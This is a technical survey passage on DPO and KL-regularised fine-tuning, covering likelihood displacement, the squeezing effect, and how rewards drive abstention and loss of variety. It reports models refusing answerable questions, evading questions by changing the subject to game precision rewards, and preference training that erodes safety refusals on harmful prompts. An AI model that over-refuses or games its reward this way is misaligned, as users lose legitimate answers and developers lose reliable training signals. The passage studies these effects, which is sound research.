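Minimising the DPO loss alone doesn't lead to the projection either. Suppose a model has a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Gradient descent on the loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. In the example, this more than doubles the pair's total probability, and when the two answers start with equal probabilities, the total always rises. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization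 through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that for such a model and non-overlapping pairs, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probability goes to zero and the preferred answers keep any positive amount. Nearly all the probability may therefore end up on answers that never appear in the data. Changing β affects how fast training reaches such a point but doesn't rule it out.

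### Training can lower both probabilities

In 2024 Arka Pal and colleagues, among others, reported that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss goes down. They call it benign if equally good answers gain the lost probability, and catastrophic if much worse ones do.

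In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned three models to give the preferred one-token answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token, before | Preferred token, at its lowest | Notable gains with a different meaning |
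|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Where the last column is "none", the notable gains were harmless because they went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" with a space in front. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it output "Yes".

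Minimum-KL updating can't account for these falls. If "No" starts at 0.85, the projection leaves it above 0.85 whatever odds training reaches, and the result is at most 0.16 nats from the reference model. Any distribution that gives "No" a probability of 0.01 is at least 1.8 nats away. That is a large departure in KL divergence, the measure DPO's derivation starts from, unlike the loss of one long answer.

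The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

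For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs favored one refusal over another rather than refusal over compliance. The exact projection could also lower the refusal rate here, because it takes probability from the rejected refusal and spreads it among all other answers, including harmful ones. But if every prompt were alike, the rejected refusal would need to have about 62% of the model's probability to explain the whole drop for Llama. The preferred refusals also became less probable, which cannot happen under the projection for separate pairs.

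More recent work has found the same pattern. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit post summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became even less probable in each of the next three. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem.

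The theory therefore correctly predicts that the pair's total probability falls, but it predicts the wrong direction for the preferred answer. The correct prediction is weak support, because the total must fall whenever the probabilities of both answers fall.

Training on preference pairs can raise the probability of the preferred answers, although an argument summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) suggests that it must fall. Let P be the reference model and Q the trained model. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log of Q(x)/P(x) is −D(P||Q), which is never positive. So if the preferred answers are a fair sample of what the reference model writes, as they might be after thorough supervised fine-tuning on them, no change to the model can raise their average log-probability. But a preferred answer is normally the winner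 of a comparison. If the reference model writes both answers, the expected average log-probability of the two can't rise, but the winner's log-probability can.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a network represents tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list, the unembedding, for each token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their unembeddings share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise an unrelated token's score more than the preferred token's.

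Suppose the unembeddings are (−2, 1) for "No", (−2, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1.5) for "Yes". The first number, which separates agreement from disagreement, is the same for "No" and "Never", so subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels it and leaves (0, 2). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 3.

| Token | Before | After the move | Exact projection at the same odds |
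|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85.0% | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Never | 5.0% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Yes | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.5% |

The move multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by 55, so the DPO loss falls even though "No" becomes less likely relative to "Yes". The projection could reach the same odds without making "Yes" more likely relative to "No", because it can adjust each token separately.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They sorted two public preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores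 for every model, and it rose in the low-scoring groups. Edit distance didn't predict the falls, although Pal and colleagues had attributed them to pairs that differ by only a few edits.

The theory treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust directly. This is a strong simplification, but the experiments make up for much of it. The one-token results show that displacement doesn't require long answers or several training examples. Razin and colleagues also found it without the initial supervised fine-tuning.

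A network's limited flexibility can also hurt a good answer that hardly appears in the comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO minimises a KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to those the model can express, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. This resembles an M-projection because the distribution being chosen is the second argument of the divergence.

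Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, all equally probable at first. The model has one adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes θ positive, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With β at 10, its probability falls from 33.3% to about 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. This happens even with unlimited, error-free data. An exact projection on the odds of the first and third answers would have slightly raised the second answer's probability.

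### The squeezing effect

Another explanation is the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses. When training pushes down a rejected answer that is already improbable, the probability lost by that answer, and by many others, goes to whatever was already most likely under the model.

The effect follows from how a network converts scores into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training lowers the last. One large step, of size 2, changes the probabilities to 94.1%, 4.8%, 1.0% and 0.03%. The second and third tokens lose at least two thirds of their probability, even though training did not target them. Minimum-KL updating would have increased each of the first three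 probabilities by the same proportion, about 1%.

If both answers in a DPO pair are single tokens whose scores can change independently, the upward push on the preferred answer exactly cancels this squeezing effect on the other tokens. In longer answers, the two pushes apply after different opening words, so they may not cancel. The network also uses the same weights in both contexts, so squeezing after the rejected answer's opening words can carry over to the preferred answer.

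According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, pairs written by the model itself should cause less squeezing, because their rejected answers are usually more probable to begin with. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the models being trained, yet refusals still collapsed. Squeezing and similarity probably contribute separately, so a dataset can avoid one and still be affected by the other.

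Several later papers refine this account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes it to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to rule out. Pairs with such answers have a small loss but can still produce a disproportionately large downward push.

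### Repairs

Razin and colleagues removed pairs with similar answers from the refusal data. They kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. The removed pairs were mostly two refusals or two harmful answers. The method needs one pass of the model over the data, but discarding at least 85% of a dataset is expensive if people wrote the judgements. DPO on a separate, human-labelled set of more varied answers also avoided the problem.

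Adding a term for the preferred answer's probability is less wasteful. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty of ln [P(w)/Q(w)] inside the loss whenever the preferred answer's probability falls below its reference value. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this as a safeguard for pairs that differ by only a few edits. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues' addition of an ordinary supervised term to DPO also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. A supervised term keeps up the probability of the listed refusal but doesn't address the similarity that shifts probability to harmful answers.

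Asadi and colleagues add a second equation instead. One version keeps the pair's total probability fixed, which is Douven and Romeijn's answer to the Judy Benjamin problem and the third row of the earlier table. The other keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, which would raise the total from 3% to 6.6% in that example. Either equation guarantees that the preferred answer's probability rises if the equation holds exactly, but the training only penalises departures from it. The product version did better in their tests and beat both plain DPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Neither version reproduces the minimum-KL total, and the better results from the version that raises the total suggest that a repair's usefulness doesn't come from being close to the projection.

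Hounie and colleagues directly limit the probability of each answer. Their model must choose among answering a request, asking a follow-up question, reporting that a tool is missing, and calling a tool. They minimise D(model||reference) while requiring a minimum log-probability per token for the correct behaviour and a maximum for each of the three wrong ones. This is still minimum-KL updating, but the required minimum prevents the preferred answer's probability from collapsing wherever training satisfies it.

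Fisch and colleagues get the missing information from a reward model. They train the language model so that differences in β ln [Q(x)/P(x)] match differences in reward across many pairs of answers, which don't need human labels. If the pairs are varied enough, this training has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, but it requires a reward model, which DPO does not.

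Pipano and colleagues change the divergence. They first show that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty version of the original problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. KL divergence is the sum of P(x) × t ln t over all answers, where t is Q(x)/P(x), and each term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the full sum, lowering one answer's probability means raising the probability of others, and their terms offset the reduction in the penalty. The faulty version omits the terms for unseen answers, so it lacks this offset. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, every optimum of the faulty problem leaves both answers in the pair at no more than 37% of their reference probability.

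They therefore replace t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting method, SquaredPO, resembles DPO, except that an answer's β grows as its probability falls. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the original model's.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

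Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling. The method clearly prevented the damage from long training, but its summaries were barely better than the original model's, so the experiment is better evidence of stability than of successful learning. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the divergence is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

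If the KL divergence were reversed to D(reference||model), the exact solution would keep the total probability of the two answers constant. The KL estimate in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, already has this divergence's gradient, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points out.

Another way to reduce squeezing, proposed in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, is supervised fine-tuning on both answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answer less improbable when DPO begins to push it down, so other answers lose probability more slowly. Removing the downward push altogether is also an option, but it may go too far, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that the push helps DPO generalise beyond its training data.

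### A direct test of the projection

Preference accuracy, the usual measure of success, can't show whether each answer became more or less likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as how often training improves the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and notes that both answers can lose probability even when those odds improve. A proper test would measure the probability of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and all other answers, before and after training.

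An experimenter could test this prediction with one-token answers, because a model gives an exact probability for every token. The experimenter would choose pairs with a large combined probability, so that the predicted shift is big enough to see, and would add together the probabilities of spelling variants of the same word. They would stop training at several odds between the two answers and compare the results with the predictions for the odds actually reached. The table gives the predictions for two answers that start at 40% each and reach odds of nine to one.

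| Account | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-KL updating | 66.1% | 7.3% | 26.5% |
| Pair's total held fixed | 72.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Gradient descent, one free score per answer | 78.3% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Likelihood displacement | below 40% | below 4.4% | above 55.6% |

The projection also multiplies the probability of every other answer by the same factor, about 1.33 here. Squeezing would instead favour the most probable of these answers, and similar unembeddings would favour tokens that lie in the direction of the difference. The pattern among the remaining answers could therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms.

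A second group of runs should hold the odds at nine to one and explicitly minimise D(model||reference) over all tokens. If those runs match the first row and ordinary DPO doesn't, the cause is that DPO's loss constrains the odds between the two answers but not their individual probabilities. If those runs don't match the first row either, then either the network can't represent the projection or gradient descent can't find it. Fitting the same network directly to the projected probabilities would help show which.

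## Rules for answers the model may decline to give

A preference pair compares two particular answers, but many rules apply to a whole kind of answer. For example, any factual claim the model makes must be correct, and any call to a tool, such as a search engine, must be made properly. Because the model controls whether it makes a claim or calls a tool, it can also comply by doing these things less often. The exp(−D) law implies that minimum-KL updating always makes them somewhat less frequent. Experiments that count claims and refusals as well as errors have mixed results, and most of the variation seems to come from how much reward the model gets for saying nothing.

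### The price of accuracy

Suppose a model answers half of all factual questions with a single claim and otherwise says it doesn't know. Its claims are correct 70% of the time, and the developer requires 95%. The divergence between the new and old shares is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.20 nats.

Minimum-KL updating therefore multiplies the odds of answering by exp(−0.20), or 0.82. The model now answers 45% of questions instead of 50%. The developer may well accept this, since the model gives more correct answers than before.

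The divergence is larger for longer answers. If an answer contains 20 claims, each right or wrong independently of the others, the divergence is 20 times as large as for a single claim.

| Claims per answer | Cost of 95% accuracy | Questions answered | Correct claims per 100 questions, before | Correct claims per 100 questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 nats | 45.0% | 35 | 43 |
| 5 | 1.00 nats | 26.8% | 175 | 128 |
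| 20 | 4.01 nats | 1.8% | 700 | 34 |

A model that can vary the length of its answers will also shorten them. If the rule requires 95% of all its claims to be correct, the update multiplies the relative probability of an answer by 0.82 for every claim it contains. A model that used to write 0, 1, 5 and 20 claims equally often would then write them 45%, 37%, 17% and 1% of the time. The average number of claims per answer would drop from 6.5 to 1.4.

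The KL divergence required depends heavily on whether the claims in an answer are independent. If all 20 claims were always right or wrong together, 95% accuracy would require only 0.20 nats for the whole answer. Real answers fall between full independence and this extreme, because a model that gets someone's birthplace right will probably also get their occupation right.

The same arithmetic applies to tools. Raising the share of valid calls from 60% to 99% requires a KL divergence of 0.46 nats per call. For a task that takes five independent calls, a model that used the tools half the time before the update would use them about 9% of the time afterward.

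The model cannot avoid a rule whose condition is in the user's prompt, because training cannot change what users ask. Under the rule "when a user asks for a capital city, name the right one 95% of the time", saying "I don't know" counts as a failure. For the model with one claim per answer, this rule requires a KL divergence of 0.82 nats, compared with 0.095 nats for the rule that applies only when the model answers. Many rules have conditions on both the prompt and the answer. For example, the model can satisfy "when a user asks for a capital city, any city you name must be right" by naming no city.

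### What the reward pays for abstaining

Developers usually train with a reward instead of an exact requirement. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, the optimum multiplies the probability of each text by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Adding up the texts in one branch, such as all those that make a claim, gives

new odds of the branch = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) inside the branch) / (average of exp(r/β) outside it),

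where both averages are under the reference model.

In the example with one claim per answer, suppose a correct claim scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1. Setting β to 0.95 then brings accuracy to 95% regardless of the score for abstaining, but the share of questions the model answers varies widely with that score.

| Reward for abstaining | Factor applied to the odds of answering | Questions answered |
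|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.00 | 85.7% |
| 0 | 2.10 | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 42.4% |

The exact requirement corresponds to the row for 0.9, which is also the average reward for an answer at 95% accuracy. This is no coincidence. If the abstentions themselves don't change, the factor applied to the odds of answering is a product of two parts:

exp[(average reward for answering − reward for abstaining) / β] × exp(−K).

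The average is taken after training, and K is the divergence of the new answers from the old ones, given that the model answers. The first factor is the effect of the reward. The second is the exp(−D) law, which acts alone only when answering and abstaining earn equal reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive a condition that leads to the same product, and observe that the KL penalty "taxes only the branch taken".

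The product helps identify which cause is responsible for an experiment's result. Developers often set β to about 0.001, and at that value a reward difference of only 0.01 points contributes ten nats. The penalty's own contribution is then negligible unless the rewards are nearly equal or the answers are very long.

The formula also assumes the model can learn which of its answers are right. On an unfamiliar question, it may only be able to choose between guessing and abstaining, in which case K is zero and only the average reward matters. Suppose 30% of its guesses are correct and abstaining earns nothing. At the same β of 0.95, the model's odds of answering would rise by about 10% if it can learn the right answers and fall by about a third if it can't.

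### Do more accurate models make fewer claims?

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) counted correct and wrong claims separately. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, used GPT-3.5 to split the biographies into single claims, and scored each biography by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. They then applied DPO, preferring the higher-scoring biography in each pair. In a second version that needed no reference text, they turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the most common answer's share.

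Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and checked the model's claims against web search results. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave Qwen3-8B one point for each answer in which a checker found no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and zero otherwise. The table gives average numbers of claims per answer. The first four rows and the last row are for biographies, either of people outside the training set or from a separate benchmark. The other two rows average six benchmarks.

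| Model and training signal | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, Wikipedia score | 13.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia score | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-1, consistency score | 13.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2, consistency score | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1, precision | 23.5 | 30.0 | 22.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1, precision and relevance | 23.5 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 10.8 |
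| Qwen3, no contradictions | 8.8 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 5.0 |

Correct claims became clearly less common only with the consistency score. The second row is the hardest to reconcile with minimum-KL updating. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, which adds 0.11 nats of KL divergence per independent claim. If the lengths of the original biographies had a standard deviation of five claims, the minimum-KL projection would have shortened them by about three claims, but they grew by almost two.

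These results show that a model can become more accurate without saying less, but they don't test KL-regularised training directly, because DPO has no explicit KL penalty and leaves the total probability of each pair undetermined. The two versions of the method differ mainly in how they score biographies, so the scoring probably explains the difference in correct claims. *FLAME* (2024) describes the tension behind such results: training for factuality alone discourages false claims, while training to follow instructions encourages long, detailed answers, and improving either factuality or instruction-following can worsen the other.

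Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone makes answers shorter, yet in their comparison the number of correct claims went up. Their reward formula may explain the increase. An answer with F correct claims out of T gets F/(T + 1). One correct claim out of one therefore gets 0.5 and twenty out of twenty get 0.95, while an answer with no claims gets 0, the lowest possible score.

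The model also avoided questions by changing the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. A judge model preferred the precision-trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised the number of correct claims to 38.3 per answer but lowered the judge's preference rate to 36.9%. A reward for relevance instead raised the preference rate to 54.4%.

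Before the reinforcement learning, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. This supervised stage cut correct claims from 23.5 to 17.5. It had no KL penalty, so selecting for precision was apparently enough to make the model give less information.

Qwen3's reward favored avoiding claims much more strongly. Omissions didn't count as errors, and "I don't know" earned the full point. Only 29% of the claims in the original biographies were correct, so a biography with the usual 30 claims would almost never pass if the checker caught every error. With β at 0.001, the exact optimum practically eliminates every answer that fails, leaving mainly short, vague or empty ones. Yet the trained model dropped about three quarters of its wrong claims and hardly any correct ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score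 on any test of general usefulness fell by more than 10%, which may have ended training well before the model reached the optimum.

### Abstentions and excessive refusals

The clearest evidence about the reward comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. The paper varied the reward for abstaining and kept β at 0.001. These are the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages.

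| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions almost disappeared when they were scored the same as a wrong answer, because a guess is sometimes right. Each increase in the reward for abstaining made abstentions more common. The KL penalty can explain very little of this. In the row for 0, accuracy among the answered questions rose from 53% to 74%, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.10 nats if each answer counts as one claim. By itself, the exp(−D) law would have raised abstentions from 7.7% to 8.4%, but they rose to 24%.

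Much of this abstaining was appropriate. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model with the neutral reward abstained 84.5% of the time. But its behaviour depended heavily on how accurately its answers were graded during training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such rules probably mark many correct answers as wrong, which lowers the average reward for answering.

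Excessive refusal can also arise without a KL penalty. Wei and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on factual questions to train a model to say "I don't know" to every training question that it had answered wrongly in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model then abstained 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. It probably generalised abstaining from the training questions to problems that it could already solve.

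The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues had a similar effect on short answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, Qwen3-8B originally gave about 20% correct answers and 71% wrong ones, and abstained on the rest. After training it gave 18% correct and 27% wrong, and abstained on 55%. When told to give its best guess, it was as accurate as before, so training hadn't erased the answers. The reward is the same for correct answers and abstentions, so the exact optimum would have made both more likely as wrong answers disappeared, without losing any correct ones. The small loss suggests that the network couldn't perfectly separate the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

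*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and tests a penalty for declining the answerable ones. Without the penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions, but false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. A penalty of 1 point gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5. Whether a question has an answer depends only on the prompt, but the model has to infer this and can wrongly decline an answerable question or try to answer an unanswerable one.

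In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), researchers trained models on questions about who held a post, or what was true, at a given time. Correctly saying that a question had no answer earned 1 point, and a perfect answer earned 2. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with these rewards made a small Qwen model better at abstaining on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the model avoided abstaining and answered many more unanswerable questions. The researchers suggest that abstaining correctly is harder than speculating when the reasoning is complex. The rewards fit this explanation, because if most questions have an answer, a model that can't tell which ones don't earns more reward by always guessing.

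### How refusal spreads despite the penalty

Che and colleagues explain how a model can come to refuse questions it could answer. They study a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this reward, a rational agent answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ = 4.5.

Let p be the model's probability of answering and v the log of the corresponding odds, with v₀ its value before training. If the answers themselves stay the same, gradient ascent changes v at a rate of

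p(1 − p) × [average reward for answering − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the effects of both the reward and the KL penalty. When the model has almost stopped answering, both effects are close to zero, so the penalty can't quickly make the model answer again.

This alone doesn't cause excessive refusal. If each question had its own adjustable v, the model would settle at v₀ plus the average reward divided by β. For small β, it would abstain only on questions where answering loses points. Che and colleagues show that excessive refusal starts when questions share parameters and guessing loses points on average across all of them. The pressure to abstain on hard questions then also reduces answers to easy ones. In their experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

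The KL penalty is also too small to prevent total refusal. If a model answers 88% of questions and loses 0.4 points per answer on average, refusing everything would raise its score by 0.35 points per question. Its divergence from the reference model would be ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, which at a β of 0.01 gives a penalty of only 0.02 points.

GRPO can change the reward the developer chose. It usually subtracts the group average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer then scores √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for errors is 1 point or 4.5. Che and colleagues point out that when answers are this rare, the threshold for answering under the 4.5-point penalty falls from 82% to 50%.

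The proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence, with training that rewards accurate confidence reports. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. Because the model no longer chooses whether to answer, it can't comply with the rule by declining.

Hounie and colleagues let the model refuse but control refusal separately for each prompt. Their model refused all harmful prompts in the test, and its helpfulness score fell by 5%. With limits on average behaviour, or with the other methods they tried, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the score by 9%.

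In a four-option test of tool use, average limits made small models better at recognising that they lacked the tool for a request, but worse at asking follow-up questions. The same happened with CPO, a preference-training method that uses no reference model, so a KL penalty isn't needed to produce this imbalance. Limits on individual prompts improved both skills more evenly. Because the test was multiple-choice, it doesn't show whether a model working freely would start to avoid tools.

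### The missing control

Most of these experiments vary the reward and keep the penalty fixed. To measure the penalty's own effect, an experimenter would have to keep the reward fixed and vary β or the direction of the divergence.

Chen, Asai and colleagues come closest to testing how the KL penalty affects avoidance. With the same reward, a β of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved both accuracy and detail. This comparison was presumably on the 4B model, because the main 8B model also used 0.001 and lost little on the same test of helpfulness. The stronger penalty reduced avoidance here, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty caused it. *When Silence Is Golden* also compares two values of β and finds slightly better answers with the lower one, but it doesn't report how often the model abstained at each value.

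Chen, Asai and colleagues use GRPO's standard KL estimate, which, as Zhang and Ba noted, has the gradient of D(reference||model). The estimate also treats the sampled text as given, so it doesn't reward the model for moving to a branch where its divergence is smaller. The factor exp(−K) is therefore missing, and experiments with this estimate can't reveal the exp(−D) law even if they show a lot of avoidance.

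Reversing the divergence also changes how strongly the penalty discourages total refusal. Che and colleagues prove that with D(reference||model), the share of questions answered can't fall below a level roughly proportional to β. The table applies both divergences to the model that answers 88% of questions and loses 0.4 points per answer, assuming its answers don't improve and all questions are alike.

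| β | Questions answered, D(model\|\|reference) | Questions answered, D(reference\|\|model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 2.2% |

Testing the exp(−D) law itself requires a reward that gives answering and abstaining the same average score at the final accuracy. In the example with one claim per answer, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.9. One group of runs would penalise D(model||reference) with β at 0.95, and the other would penalise D(reference||model) with β at 0.38. At the optimum, both groups reach 95% accuracy, but the first answers 45% of questions and the second still answers 50%.

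Longer answers would make the difference easier to detect. If each answer contains 20 independent claims and accuracy must be exactly 95%, the model is predicted to answer 1.8% of questions under the usual divergence and 50% under the reversed one. The experimenter would have to calculate the penalty over whole answers, including its effect on whether the model answers or declines, and use questions on which the model can learn to be more accurate. The average number of correct claims per question, counting a declined question as zero, would show how much information users lose.

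## Targets for average reward: lost variety and heavy tails

Rewards influence whether a model answers a prompt and, when there are several good answers, how often it gives each one. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that gives many different answers, but the exact optimum can still favor only a few of them, and training often reduces variety further. The penalty can also fail when rewards have no upper limit, because average reward can then become enormous while the KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero.

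### How much variety the exact optimum keeps

Under the tilted optimum Q, the odds between two answers y and z to the same prompt are

Q(y)/Q(z) = [P(y)/P(z)] × exp[(r(y) − r(z))/β].

With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by 7.4, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by nearly 500 million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the same calculation for β = 0.001, a common setting, where a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as one that was equally probable before tuning. Reward models rarely give two good essays the same score, so at low β even a trivial difference in score gives one of them nearly all of their combined probability.

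For mathematics and programming, developers often give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which they call a verifiable reward. The relative odds of two correct answers then stay the same for any β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 30% of its attempts and by a rare method in 3%, and fails in the other 67%. With a small β, the optimal model uses the common method 91% of the time and the rare one 9%. Both methods become about three times as frequent, so the common one remains ten times as frequent as the rare one.

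A rarer answer can become as probable as a common one if its reward is higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally probable at the optimum when β is 0.132. At β = 0.15 the common answer is slightly more probable, at 0.05 the rare one is 22 times as probable, and at 0.01 it is ten billion times as probable. The β that makes two answers equally probable depends on the pair, so no single β can balance all the good answers.

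Reversing the divergence doesn't solve the problem. Machine-learning textbooks describe minimising D(model||target) as "mode-seeking" and minimising D(target||model) as "mass-covering", which suggests that a penalty on D(reference||model) would preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this penalty changes the target. The optimum becomes βP(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is above the highest reward and set so that the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both formulas to an invented prompt with β = 0.05.

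| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum with D(model\|\|reference) | Optimum with D(reference\|\|model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 1% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| All others | 0 | 98% | practically 0% | 4.9% |

The supposedly mass-covering penalty all but removes the second-best answer and leaves almost 5% of the probability on worthless ones.

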